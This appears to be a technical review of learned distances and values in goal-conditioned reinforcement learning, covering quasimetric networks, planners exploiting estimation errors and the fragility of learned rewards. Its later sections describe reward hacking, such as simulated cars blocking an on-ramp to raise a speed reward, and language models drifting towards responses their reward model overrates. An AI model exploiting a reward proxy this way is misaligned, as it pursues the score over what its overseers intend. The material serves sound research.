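Yamada and colleagues point out that the quasimetric structure doesn't show which movements are possible or which paths are blocked. QRL gets this information only from the transitions in its data. A related method applies a limit at every sampled state, but it assumes the agent can move equally fast in all directions. Yamada and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that can turn and drive forwards or backwards but cannot slide sideways. If it turns, drives forwards, turns back and reverses, it ends up slightly to one side of where it began. Their method, ReQRL, estimates from data what such short sequences of actions can achieve. It also estimates where the walls are and discourages distances that shrink towards a wall. On OGBench, it largely outperformed both earlier methods.

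Quasimetric networks guarantee the inequality by calculating distance in two steps. An encoder turns each state into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a fixed type of formula computes the distance between two embeddings. The metric residual network (MRN) adds an ordinary straight-line distance to a term that counts only coordinates that are larger at the start than at the goal, so the reverse trip can have a different length. IQE takes the interval from the start's coordinate to the goal's wherever the goal's is larger, and measures the total length that these intervals cover. For a start at (0, 1) and a goal at (2, 3), the intervals run from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3, which together cover 3 units. The reverse trip has length 0 because neither coordinate increases.

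*Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings* (2022) argues that a formula for learned distances should be able to represent every quasimetric and ideally nothing else, and links both properties to generalisation. *An Inductive Bias for Distances* (2020) trained networks that obey the triangle inequality on up to 50,000 pairs of points from graphs with more than 100,000 points. On unseen pairs, these networks tended to predict shortest-path lengths better than a network based on straight-line distance, and often better than a plain network.

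### A looser alternative

Kang and colleagues propose a less strict structure, the latent alignment network (LAN). It uses one encoder for states and another for goals, and the value is minus the straight-line distance between the two embeddings:

$$V(s,g) = -\lVert \varphi_S(s) - \varphi_G(g) \rVert_2.$$

Training can place two squares on opposite sides of a wall far apart in the embedding, even though their map coordinates are close. Since the encoders differ, the distance from a state to itself need not be zero, and the triangle inequality can fail. But the formula limits the size of the failure. With d = −V,

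$$d(a,c) \le d(a,b) + d(b,b) + d(b,c),$$

so a violation can be no larger than the distance the network gives from b to itself. A fifth of the training examples use the current state as the goal, which should keep that distance small. LAN is therefore closer to a quasimetric network than it first appears.

The full agent, LAVL, adds a continuity penalty, which discourages large changes in value between consecutive recorded states, and a two-level policy, which first picks a subgoal and then the actions to reach it. LAVL achieved the best result on 20 of 22 OGBench datasets. Another two-level method did better on the remaining two, both humanoid mazes. The table gives some of the success rates that Kang and colleagues report. HIQL is a two-level method with a plain value network.

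| Task | GCIVL | QRL | HIQL | LAVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a giant maze, short trajectories | 0% | 50% | 0% | 95% |
| Four-legged robot in a giant maze, short trajectories | 0% | 0% | 2% | 82% |
| Humanoid in a giant maze, short trajectories | 0% | 0% | 3% | 80% |
| Robot arm, one cube | 53% | 5% | 15% | 83% |
| Robot arm, three cubes | 1% | 0% | 3% | 11% |
| Robot arm, drawer, window and locks | 42% | 5% | 38% | 88% |

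LAN accounts for only part of these results. With a single-level policy, replacing GCIVL's plain network with LAN raised success from 16% to 52% in a large maze and from 53% to 68% with one cube. In a giant maze, success rose only from 0% to 1%, and reaching 83% required the two-level policy. For the point agent in a giant maze, the continuity penalty mattered most, raising LAVL's success from 28% to 91%.

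Kang and colleagues also tried other architectures inside LAVL, and LAN's advantage over them depended on the task. With a suitable continuity penalty, IQE matched LAN's best results in that comparison, reaching 78% for the four-legged robot in the giant maze and 80% for the humanoid. LAN did clearly better for the point in the giant maze, where no other architecture exceeded 46%, and on the robot-arm tasks. With one cube, for example, LAN reached 79% and the others at most 40%. Each average comes from only three training runs.

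A fully symmetric distance, with the same encoder for states and goals, also did well in the two mazes with legged robots and avoided the leak in the value plots. Avoiding the leak therefore requires neither exact quasimetric structure nor a difference between directions. Separate encoders are not enough on their own. When Kang and colleagues kept LAN's two encoders but combined their outputs with a dot product, the humanoid's success rate fell from 80% to 0%. The contrastive method of Eysenbach and colleagues also leaked when it scored pairs by a dot product. It leaked very little when it used a distance between embeddings, although its estimates had irregular ripples throughout the maze.

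### From short trips to long ones

If a network has learned every short distance correctly, the triangle inequality might give the right behaviour on long trips without further training. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study when this happens. A policy has horizon generalisation if, for a fixed distance c, being optimal for every start and goal less than c apart implies that it is optimal for every start and goal. They prove this for a policy that always takes the action with the smallest quasimetric distance to the goal. Their simplest proof assumes deterministic outcomes, and they extend it to random ones.

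The proof repeatedly doubles the range over which the policy is optimal. If a goal is less than 2c away, the planner can pick a waypoint less than c away on the shortest route. With a quasimetric, the best action towards the waypoint is also a best action towards the goal, a property that Myers and colleagues call planning invariance. The policy is already optimal for the trip to the waypoint, so its first action towards the goal is optimal too. The same argument extends the range to 4c, 8c and so on.

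The proof requires the policy to be optimal on every short trip, including the two-step trip through the doorway in the two-room world. If the data leave out the doorway, the proof no longer applies to any trip between the rooms. Myers and colleagues describe this requirement as a coverage assumption on the training data, and their result covers only unseen pairs of states that each appeared in training.

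Real agents lose some accuracy each time the distance doubles. Myers and colleagues write η for the fraction of the success rate that remains after a doubling. They define an agent's reach as its success rate added up over all distances, in units of c. In the worst case,

$$\text{reach} = 1 + \frac{\eta}{1-2\eta} \quad \text{for } \eta < \tfrac{1}{2},$$

and reach is infinite when η is at least one half, because the range then grows at least as fast as success declines. An infinite reach is compatible with poor results at any particular distance. With η = 0.5, only 3% of the original success rate remains after five doublings. With η = 0.8, 33% remains.

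In a simple navigation task, η was about 0.8 for a contrastive method with a quasimetric network and about 0.5 for contrastive methods that used a straight-line distance between embeddings. The contrastive method with a plain network did worse. Myers and colleagues then trained simulated robots on goals up to 10 metres away and tested them on more distant ones. For a four-legged robot in an S-shaped corridor, success at 30 metres was 93% of success at 15 metres with the quasimetric network, compared with 10% for a standard contrastive method. Success at 50 metres was 25% of success at 25 metres with the quasimetric network and 0% with the standard method. The quasimetric network had a smaller advantage with a humanoid, at 69% against 60% from 15 to 30 metres and 24% against 16% from 25 to 50 metres. Because η fell sharply with distance, the formula for infinite reach, which assumes a constant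 η, does not describe these robots well.

### Adding recorded outcomes

A quasimetric network still has to learn the best policy's distances from data that a worse policy collected. Random outcomes make this harder for QRL, because its objective limits the distance to one step for every recorded transition, however lucky. Temporal Metric Distillation, the method Myers and colleagues introduced in their work on offline quasimetric representations, is designed to handle both problems. It starts from the contrastive distance of the policy that collected the data and uses a quasimetric network to enforce the triangle inequality. It then trains the network to meet two further conditions:

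$$d(s,(s,a)) = 0, \qquad e^{-d((s,a),g)} = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[e^{-d(s',g)}].$$

Here (s, a) means state s with action a already chosen. Under the first condition, choosing an action adds no distance, so by the triangle inequality the distance from s to the goal is at most the distance from (s, a) to the goal when a is the best action. The second condition averages over possible next states, so a lucky outcome counts only in proportion to its probability. Myers and colleagues prove that applying these conditions repeatedly leads to the best policy's distance if the data cover every state and action.

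On OGBench, the method succeeded 69% of the time with a humanoid in a medium maze with short trajectories, compared with 36% for the standard contrastive method and 18% for QRL. With a four-legged robot in a maze with random teleporters, it succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 20% for the contrastive method and 2% for QRL. But with a simple point agent in a teleporter maze, GCIVL with a plain network did better, at 44% compared with the method's 29%. Longer routes were still difficult. In a giant maze with short trajectories, the four-legged robot succeeded only 3% of the time.

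Multistep quasimetric estimation, from Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the next state in the second condition with a state k steps later on the same trajectory:

$$e^{-d((s,a),g)} \leftarrow \mathbb{E}\,[\gamma^k\, e^{-d(s_{t+k},\,g)}].$$

Information about distant goals then travels many steps in one update. In most updates the method picks k at random, favouring nearby states, and in the rest it uses k = 1 to keep neighbouring distances consistent. On a humanoid in a giant maze, this mixture succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 0% for k = 1 alone and 2% for k = 50 alone. The longer steps follow the policy that collected the data, so the target partly reflects that policy's detours. Zheng and colleagues prove that their agent does at least as well as that policy when the world is small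 and the data cover every state and action.

Across 19 simulated datasets, the method's success rate averaged 36%, compared with 19% for HIQL, the next best, and 13% for Temporal Metric Distillation. Zheng and colleagues also built a maze 50% larger in each dimension than OGBench's giant ones. After training on trajectories only four metres long, a four-legged robot using the method succeeded there 28% of the time, while no other method exceeded 1%.

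The method also worked on robot-arm tasks, where QRL had failed. It succeeded 77% of the time in the scene with the drawer, window and locks, compared with 51% for a TD method with a plain network. However, HIQL did better on most of the arm tasks when the robot had only camera images. Zheng and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm, using training data in which no trajectory combined several tasks. The method placed one object correctly in 12 of 15 trials, two objects in 10, three in 4 and four in 2. None of the three other methods placed all four.

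### Does exact metric structure help or hinder learning?

The case against exact structure is that, during training, a policy's distances may not form a quasimetric, even though the best policy's do. Suppose a half-trained agent can get from square a to the doorway in 5 steps and from the doorway to square c in 5, but wanders for 40 steps when its goal is to get from a to c. No quasimetric network can represent all three distances. The least-squares compromise is 15, 15 and 30, which triples the two short distances to reduce the long one. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* notes that TD learning relies on representing such intermediate values accurately, so a quasimetric network may bring only minor benefits there. Kang and colleagues give the same explanation for LAN's advantage over exact quasimetric networks.

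Contrastive learning avoids this conflict if it estimates the distances of the single policy that collected the data, because those distances already obey the triangle inequality. In their work on contrastive distances, Myers and colleagues used a two-dimensional navigation task to test the benefit of a quasimetric network, which enforces this inequality. Their agent reached about 80% of goals, while the best earlier method reached about 50%. One earlier method used the same contrastive features without a quasimetric network, so comparing against it isolates the network's effect fairly well.

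Quasimetric structure might help even if the estimated distances are inaccurate. *NFTR* (2026) measures the detour that a possible subgoal w would add between a state s and a goal g, d(s, w) + d(w, g) − d(s, g), and uses it to weight the examples that train the policy. A quasimetric network always satisfies the triangle inequality, so this detour is never negative, even before training. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) says that multistep quasimetric estimation improves generalisation to long trips, but warns that the method can be sensitive to a quasimetric structure that does not suit the task.

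The results conflict most on robot-arm tasks, where Kang and colleagues found that IQE tended to reduce success, while Zheng and colleagues got good results with MRN. Exact structure can therefore work for manipulation, but the two experiments also differ in their training targets and policies. LAVL's published results are higher than those of multistep quasimetric estimation on several shared datasets, including 82% against 35% for a four-legged robot in a giant maze with short trajectories. But LAVL has a two-level policy and the multistep method does not. A fairer comparison, which neither paper includes, would train LAN, IQE and MRN with the same multistep targets and policy.

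## Why do planners and policies seek out the errors?

A planner compares many options and picks the one with the smallest predicted distance. A prediction can be small because the option is good or because the estimate is too low, so the chosen option's estimate tends to be too low even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose a planner compares 10,000 action sequences that would all leave the agent equally far from the goal, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 steps. The chosen sequence's estimate will be about 7.7 steps too low on average. With 100 sequences the bias is about 5.0 steps, and with a million it is about 9.7, so comparing more sequences increases the bias, but slowly.

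The bias is smaller in most real cases than in this example. A single network tends to make similar errors on similar inputs, and an error that all the options share does not change their order. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.75, the bias would fall from 7.7 steps to 3.9. Real plans also differ in quality. If the true distances had a standard deviation of 10 steps and the errors were independent, the estimate for the chosen plan would be only about 1.5 steps too short. The bias is therefore largest when the differences between options are small compared with the errors. This often happens with faraway goals, because discounting gives long distances similar values.

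Training can involve the same selection. An actor learns to choose the actions its critic scores highest, and a language model learns to produce the responses its reward model scores highest. In Q-learning, every training target uses the smallest distance estimate among the possible next moves. With four equally good moves and the errors above, each target would be about 2.1 steps too short, and later targets would build on that underestimate.

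Estimates for rarely tried options have larger errors, so a planner chooses these options more often than it should. Suppose thousands of trips have confirmed that a familiar route takes 20 steps, while 100 alternatives each take 24 steps on average and the agent has tried each one once. If single trips vary with a standard deviation of 2 steps, there is a 90% chance that at least one alternative had a lucky trip of under 20 steps, and the planner will then prefer it to the better route. With ten trips for each alternative, this would almost never happen. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a program picks a poor option with few samples over a good one with plenty of data.

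### From the data's average error to the policy's

Training reports the average error over the training distribution. An agent's performance depends on the error where its own policy goes. Write x for a state and action, e(x) for the size of the error there, d^D(x) for how often x appears in the data and d^π(x) for how often policy π visits it. Multiplying and dividing by d^D(x) gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] = \sum_x d^\pi(x)\,e(x) = \sum_x \frac{d^\pi(x)}{d^D(x)}\,d^D(x)\,e(x) \;\le\; C_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_D[e],$$

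where C_π is the largest value of the ratio d^π(x)/d^D(x). The policy's average error is thus at most the data's average error multiplied by this ratio, which theorists call the concentrability coefficient. If the policy goes anywhere that the data never do, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

Suppose one region makes up 0.1% of the data, and the estimate is wrong by 40 steps there and exact everywhere else. The average error over the data is only 0.04 steps, which an engineer could easily overlook. For a policy that spends half its time in the region, the average error is 20 steps. The ratio of the region's frequency under the policy to its frequency in the data is 0.5/0.001 = 500, and 500 × 0.04 = 20, so the bound is exact in this case.

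Jiang and Xie apply the bound to the Bellman error, the mismatch between the estimate for a state and action and the reward plus the discounted estimate for what follows. They show that the error in a policy's predicted return equals its average Bellman error, over the states and actions that the policy visits, divided by 1 − γ. Because training controls the squared error, the ratio enters as a square root:

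$$|\text{predicted return} - \text{true return}| \le \frac{\sqrt{C_\pi}}{1-\gamma} \times \text{(root mean square Bellman error on the data)}.$$

With a ratio of 500 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is about 2,200, so a root mean square error of 0.01 on the data allows an error of about 22 in the predicted return.

This bound applies to a policy chosen in advance. An agent that optimises a learned estimate chooses its policy after the errors have formed, and its choice depends on them. A guarantee for such an agent requires all-policy coverage, meaning that the ratio must be moderate for every policy the agent might end up with. Jiang and Xie point out that this can be impossible even with the best possible dataset. In a tree-shaped world, where each sequence of actions leads to a different place, two actions per step and 20 steps give 1,048,576 endpoints. However the data is distributed, at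 least one endpoint gets less than a millionth of it, and some policy always ends there.

The bound describes the worst case, though, in which all the error lies where the policy goes most often compared with the data. It also ignores generalisation. If the true value rises in a straight line along a corridor and the network can represent only straight lines, data from the first ten squares determine the value of the hundredth, even though the ratio there is infinite. Jiang and Xie give a tighter version for estimates that are linear in a set of features. It requires the data to cover the combinations of features that the policy meets, not every state. In some cases the data need to cover only the policy's average features, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. When the ratio is large, the data alone cannot guarantee a good result, and how bad the result is depends on what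 the network learned to output for states the data don't cover.

### Wormholes in graph search

Graph search is especially sensitive to false short distances because it compares so many pairs of states. Eysenbach and colleagues described the problem in *Search on the Replay Buffer* and called these errors wormholes. Their planner uses 1,000 stored observations as the nodes of its graph, which makes 999,000 ordered pairs. If a network gave a false short distance to one pair in 1,000, the graph would contain about 1,000 wormholes. A shortest-path search would use any that seemed to save steps.

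The method reduces this problem in three ways. First, the planner discards every link with a predicted distance above a limit, which was 3 steps in the main experiments. The agent follows the shortest path through the remaining links, heads for the first waypoint and then plans again. Success depended heavily on the limit. If it was too low, the search found no path to the goal, and if it was too high, the graph included more links with underestimated distances.

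Second, the network predicts a probability for each number of steps, or bin, which lets it represent unreachable goals. Unless the agent is at the goal, the training target is the prediction for the next state, shifted one bin further from the goal. For example, if the next state has a 70% chance of being three steps from the goal and a 30% chance of being four, the target for the current state is 70% for four steps and 30% for five. Without the bins, the agent did worse than one that moved at random.

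Third, Eysenbach and colleagues train three networks with separate weights on the same data and use the largest of the three predicted distances. A wormhole then appears only if all three networks make the same mistake. If each network made it independently for one pair in 1,000, all three would make it for one pair in a billion. Using three networks raised success by 10–20% for goals at least ten steps away. Taking the average worked about as well as taking the maximum. This makes sense when links are limited to 3 steps, since predictions of 2, 18 and 20 steps average 13.3. To save time, Eysenbach and colleagues also tried sharing the image-processing layers among the three networks, but the predictions for distant pairs became highly correlated and the wormholes came back.

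Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method in simulated houses, where the agent saw only images of its surroundings and the goal. It reached about 90% of goals up to 20 steps away, while the success of every earlier method fell quickly with distance. One of those methods also searched a graph, but it learned its distances from a random policy. Using that method's policy for short trips made no difference to the results, so the better distances probably explain the gap. In 22 houses outside the training set, the researchers collected 1,000 random observations per house and built a graph from them without retraining the network. The agent reached almost 80% of goals ten steps away and 40% of goals 20 steps away. Without the search, the same policy reached less than 20% of the goals at ten steps and almost none at 20.

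Wormholes are still a problem for newer agents. Opryshko, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, added graph search to agents that had already finished training, and left their value functions and policies unchanged. They found that a strict limit on link length often cut the graph into pieces, because noisy estimates made some necessary links look too long. They therefore keep every link but make long ones extremely expensive. Below a threshold τ, a link costs its predicted distance x, and from τ upwards it costs

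$$x \times 1000^{\,x/\tau}.$$

With τ = 24, two 23-step links have a total weight of 46, while one 48-step link has a weight of 48 million. The planner therefore uses a long link only when no chain of short ones exists.

For a point agent in OGBench's giant maze, trained on short trajectories, this search raised HIQL's success rate from 0.0% to 80.9%. For a humanoid, the rate rose from 4.4% to 78.1%. Since the value function stayed the same, its short-range estimates must already have been good enough, and the original agent failed because it relied on the long-range ones. But in a medium maze with a four-legged robot, the search reduced QRL's success rate from 62% to 40%. On robot-arm tasks it raised success by at most two percentage points, because the data contained few states between the start and the goal.

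Opryshko and colleagues also varied the number of shortcuts directly. In this comparison, they linked each state to a fixed number of its nearest neighbours, using the straight-line distance between body positions, which ignores walls. The results below are for the humanoid in the giant maze.

| Links from each state | Success rate | Trials with no path to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2% | 100% |
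| 5 | 28.1% | 64% |
| 10 | 59.4% | 0% |
| 20 | 18.8% | 0% |
| 50 | 3.2% | 0% |

With 50 links per state, the planner always found a path, but the agent did no better than it had without search. The extra links added routes that looked short but that the humanoid could not follow.

The threshold for learned distances, τ, can matter just as much. For HIQL with the four-legged robot in the giant maze, success fell from 78.6% with τ = 12 to 19.0% with τ = 24 and 1.1% with τ = 48, when the agent also aimed for waypoints up to twice τ away. The humanoid did better with the two higher thresholds than with the lowest, so the best threshold depends on the agent.

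A planner can also overrate a route because of lucky outcomes in the data rather than an error by the network. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studies mazes with teleporters that send the agent to one of three exits at random, some of which may be dead ends. Because a few recorded trips come out near the goal, ordinary planners treat the teleporter as a reliable shortcut. The icy ledge produced the same kind of error in step-count regression. Bae and colleagues score each link using all the places that recorded trips reached after it, and remove the link if any of those places is a dead end. They report large gains over earlier methods, especially on long tasks with random outcomes.

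### False local optima

A wormhole makes a planner choose a route that does not exist, but an error in the distance can also have the opposite effect and keep an agent from taking a real route. Suppose the agent in the two-room world uses the map distance. It stands just west of the wall, at the wall's northern end, and its goal is the square directly opposite on the east side. The map distance is 2. Moving south or west would raise it to 3, and the agent cannot move north or east. If it only makes moves that reduce the estimate, it will stay by the wall indefinitely.

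Bagatella and Martius (2023), in *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, define such a trap as a state that is not the best overall but has a higher value than every other state the agent can reach from it in one step. They prove that the exact values of the best policy never contain one. The distance d(s, g) is one step plus the expected distance after the best move, so at least one possible next state must be closer to the goal than s is. Any trap in a learned value function is therefore an estimation error. It can arise because the trap's estimated value is too high or because the estimated values of the correct next states are too low.

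The depth of a trap is the largest number of steps an agent can look ahead without finding a state that looks better. In the two-room example, the first square with a map distance below 2 is just south of the goal, nine steps away through the doorway, so the trap has depth 8. Bagatella and Martius show that a planner fails if it looks no further ahead than the trap's depth and finds a better state if it looks further, provided its world model is exact and its search finds the best plan. An actor trained on the critic corresponds to a planner that looks one step ahead, so it can get stuck in a trap of any depth.

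Bagatella and Martius tested this on four simulated tasks, each with 200,000 transitions, or about two hours of experience, collected by a curiosity-driven agent. Planning with a world model tended to beat the actor, even though both used the same learned values. Planning 15 steps ahead still failed on the longer tasks. In a large maze, for example, moving to the state with the highest value left the agent stuck in a corner. They then looked for traps at least 15 steps deep along the agent's paths. In most of the tasks, successful runs tended to contain fewer of these traps, and the difference was clearest in the maze. The counts are noisy because they come from sampled states and a learned world model.

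To deal with deep traps, Bagatella and Martius replace each long-range estimate with a combination of short-range ones along a path through a graph of stored states. They make the standard for linking states as strict as possible while keeping the agent connected to the goal. The planner then uses the combined values instead of aiming for one waypoint at a time. This raised success significantly on the two longest tasks, the maze and one that required pressing buttons in the right order. Their standard version favours rarely visited states when choosing nodes for the graph. When they instead drew nodes evenly from the recorded data, which gives frequently visited places most of the nodes, success on the long tasks fell sharply.

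An estimate can mislead an agent without trapping it. Each step along a correct path reduces the true distance by one. If every estimate had an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 steps, about 36% of correct steps would appear to lead away from the goal. Discounting makes such mistakes more common far from the goal. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the goal, independent value errors with a standard deviation of 0.001 would almost never reverse the order of two neighbouring states ten steps away, but would do so 45% of the time at 400 steps.

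In *Occupancy Reward Shaping*, Venugopal, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often the value falls along expert paths through a giant maze. They calculated the values exactly and then added random noise. Even very small amounts made the value fall at a large share of steps, and the values became noisier further from the goal. This shows how sensitive such values are to noise, but it doesn't measure how wrong a trained critic is.

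Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained networks when they measured how often GCIVL's value network put states in the right order. With a plain network, the score dropped quickly as the discount factor rose, in some cases approaching the 0.5 that random ordering would give. Lowering the discount factor is difficult because some of the mazes allow up to 4,000 steps, and Kang and colleagues say that information about the goal spreads across them only with a discount factor above 0.995. Their own architecture, LAN, kept the order largely intact even with a discount factor close to 1.

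*Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) tested the distances between a world model's compressed representations of states, which many planners try to minimise. In a medium maze, the correlation between these distances and the true number of steps was 0.82 near the goal but 0.27 over a range of up to 30 blocks. Moving to a state with a smaller distance was usually a step in the right direction three hops from the goal, but was no better than chance at twelve hops. In a two-room world with a doorway at the bottom and the goal in the right-hand room, all the world models tested placed much of the left-hand room close to the goal.

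### What new data can correct

An agent that keeps learning has some protection, because it goes to the states it overrates and collects data there. In the two-room trap, the estimated distance is 2, and bumping into the wall leaves the agent on the same square. The TD target is one step plus the smallest estimate among the squares the agent can reach in one move, so the estimate rises to 1 + 2 = 3. In a lookup table, further updates keep raising the estimates on that side of the wall until the route through the doorway looks shorter and the agent takes it. Steier (2025) argues in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can create its own data coverage by exploring, but cannot improve the coverage of a fixed dataset.

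This protection works mainly against overestimates, because the agent may never visit a state that looks worse than it is. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested whether critics could predict the results of a strong policy taken from another agent, in a task where a simulated dog learns to run. A critic trained without a planner greatly underestimated the results and predicted almost the same value for every episode, which suggests that its training data contained no comparable behaviour. The paper concludes that using a planner during training can partly correct such errors, because the planner tries many random action sequences and some of them reach underrated or unexplored states.

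The training rule must also be able to learn from failure. Unlike step-count regression, TD learning can do this, but it still has to learn about the behaviour the agent carries out. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) examines agents in which a planner chooses the actions while the critic learns the value of a separate policy network. It found that the critic kept overestimating values even though the agent kept collecting data. The data contained the planner's actions, but the critic had to score the policy network's, many of which never appeared in the data. The paper's remedy is to keep the policy network close to the recorded actions.

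*DPMPC* (2026) divides the critic's error in such agents into the error in estimating the policy network's value and the error caused by the difference between the policy network and the planner. More data would reduce the first error but not the second, which disappears only when the policy network and the planner choose actions in the same way. A common type of policy network outputs a single bell curve over actions, so it cannot match a planner that sometimes produces one plan and sometimes a very different one.

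A frozen estimate never gets corrected. If the agent by the wall could not update its map distance, it would get stuck there on every attempt. Steier notes that when the data leave out something the target policy needs, which makes the coverage ratio infinite, no method can guarantee an improvement without further assumptions. Engineers can still restrict how the agent uses the estimate. For example, they can penalise long links, as Opryshko and colleagues do, or lower the scores of options with little data, an approach called pessimism.

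## Do learned reward functions fail in the same way?

Learned reward functions are also unreliable for states missing from their data, and an agent that maximises them seeks out the states they overrate. But they are harder to check than learned distances. A distance must be zero at the goal and no longer than any detour, and an engineer can test a network against both rules without knowing the true distances. The engineer can also easily measure a distance by counting steps. No such rules apply to reward functions in general. If a network gives an unvisited square a reward of 50, comparing it with the rewards of other squares can't show that it is wrong, so only someone who knows what the reward should be can detect the error.

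Errors in a learned reward can also do more harm than errors in a learned distance, because the agent can collect a false reward at every step. A distance that is wrongly short usually just sends the agent to a place that doesn't help. Suppose the true reward is 1 per step on every west-room square and 0 on every east-room square, and the network is wrong about only one of the 51 squares, an unvisited east-room square to which it assigns 1.2. With γ = 0.99, staying in the west room gives a discounted return of 100. Under the learned reward, walking 15 steps to the overrated square and staying there gives at least 0.99¹⁵ × 120, or about 103. The best policy for the learned reward is therefore to leave the west room and never return.

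### Training a new agent on a frozen reward

Engineers usually judge a learned reward function by the agent that trained alongside it. In Christiano and colleagues' procedure, engineers keep refitting the reward model to new comparisons while the agent trains. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the finished reward function and tested whether they could use it to train a new agent from scratch. They call the original agent the sampler and the new one the relearner. They used a program to generate the comparisons from a known true reward, so they could score both agents by that reward.

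McKinney and colleagues ran one test in HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot earns reward for running forwards and loses some for effort. They trained each reward function on 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, collected over 50 rounds. They varied the sampler's total practice from 1 million to 8 million steps, or from 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round. For each setting, they learned ten reward functions and trained five relearners on each. More practice raised the sampler's true return but lowered the relearners', so judging the reward functions by the sampler's return would have favoured those that were worst at training a new agent.

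Every setting used the same number of comparisons, so a shortage of them cannot explain this. But the clips ranged from poor to good running with 1 million steps, and were concentrated on good running with 8 million. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in the second case the reward model overfits to good behaviour and learns little about the transition from bad to good. A relearner starts with random movements, so it needs a reward that is higher for a slightly better attempt than for a hopeless one. The sampler no longer needed this by the end, because earlier versions of the reward had already helped it past that stage.

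This explanation is a hypothesis, and the experiments did not test it by adding comparisons of poor running to the 8-million-step data. The effect also did not appear in a ten-by-ten gridworld where the agent had to go from the lower left corner to the lower right. There, relearners did slightly better than their samplers, and extra practice did no clear harm. Yet the measured difference between the learned and true reward functions grew after 400,000 steps, so a reward function can become less accurate without making new agents perform worse. McKinney and colleagues think such a small world may make gradual decline unlikely, because the sampler either finds the best policy for the current reward or explores too little to learn anything useful.

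### False rewards in an unvisited room

The other main test used a 20-by-20 grid in which a wall with a two-square gap separated an inner room from an outer one. The agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. Samplers usually stayed there, so they collected little data from the outer room. When a single network learned the reward, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost no reward. In the failures, the network had given squares in the outer room a higher reward than any square in the data, so the relearner went there.

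These false rewards have a different cause from the values that leak through walls. The network received each square as a separate on-off input, without coordinates, so its inputs contained no information about which squares were close together. The weights on an unvisited square's input kept their random starting values, which made the predicted reward there largely arbitrary.

McKinney and colleagues then trained five networks on different resamplings of the comparisons and averaged their normalised rewards. Every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, while the samplers performed much as before. Averaging reduces the highest false reward. Suppose 200 unvisited squares have a true reward of 0 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 4, and the best inside square has a reward of 10. With one network, the highest false reward would be about 11 on average, enough to attract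 the agent. Averaging five networks with independent errors would lower this to about 4.9. As with wormholes, the benefit shrinks if the networks make the same errors.

McKinney and colleagues stress that their tasks and true reward functions are simple. HalfCheetah's reward, for example, is close to a linear function of the network's inputs. Using ensembles and training the sampler less helped on these tasks, but might not help at a larger scale. Relearning failures also appeared in earlier work on Atari games, but possibly for other reasons.

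### Repairing a reward function that a person wrote

A handwritten reward function assigns a deliberate value even to states that nobody has compared. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from such a function and learn only a correction, g, from comparisons:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

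Handwritten rewards also have faults. In a traffic simulation, rewarding high average speed led self-driving cars to block a motorway on-ramp so that other vehicles could not merge. The repair method trains a policy on the current reward and compares its runs with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. It then refits the correction and repeats these steps.

A comparison between two runs does not determine which run's reward to change. Suppose the written reward gives a run with a blocked ramp a total of 10 and a normal run 6, but an evaluator prefers the normal run. Either raising the normal run's total or lowering the other run's would fix the ranking. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues penalise changes to the preferred run's reward, so training mostly lowers the other run's. They also penalise changes to both runs' rewards in any pair that the written reward already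 ranked correctly. This suits reward functions whose main fault is overrating bad behaviour, which is the kind of error an optimiser exploits. With the standard comparison loss, performance was lower and less stable, and the repaired reward wrongly favoured poor actions taken by the reference policy.

The method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, on four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a gridworld where an agent waters tomatoes. The researchers averaged three runs per task and generated the comparisons from a known reward. They also proved that once the repaired policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, but the proof assumes error-free judgements on every pair of runs from the two policies.

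Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then repeated the relearning test on the first three tasks. New policies trained with new random seeds achieved near-optimal results on all of them. Training these policies for longer than the repair lasted gave the same or better results in traffic control and pandemic restrictions, but in insulin dosing, performance declined after substantially more training. They therefore recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as the repair.

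These results are much better than those for HalfCheetah. The handwritten starting point may be the reason, but the tasks and training methods also differ, and the retraining test did not include reward functions learned from scratch on the same tasks.

### How language models move away from their comparison data

Unlike a relearner, a language model starts inside the data that trained its reward function. Developers first train it to imitate example responses, then fit the reward model to comparisons of its responses. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more common, including any that the reward model scores too highly, and the model's responses gradually become less like the compared ones. The score can then keep rising while the quality that people perceive stalls or falls, a problem called overoptimisation. The usual defence is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures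 how far the model's response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model.

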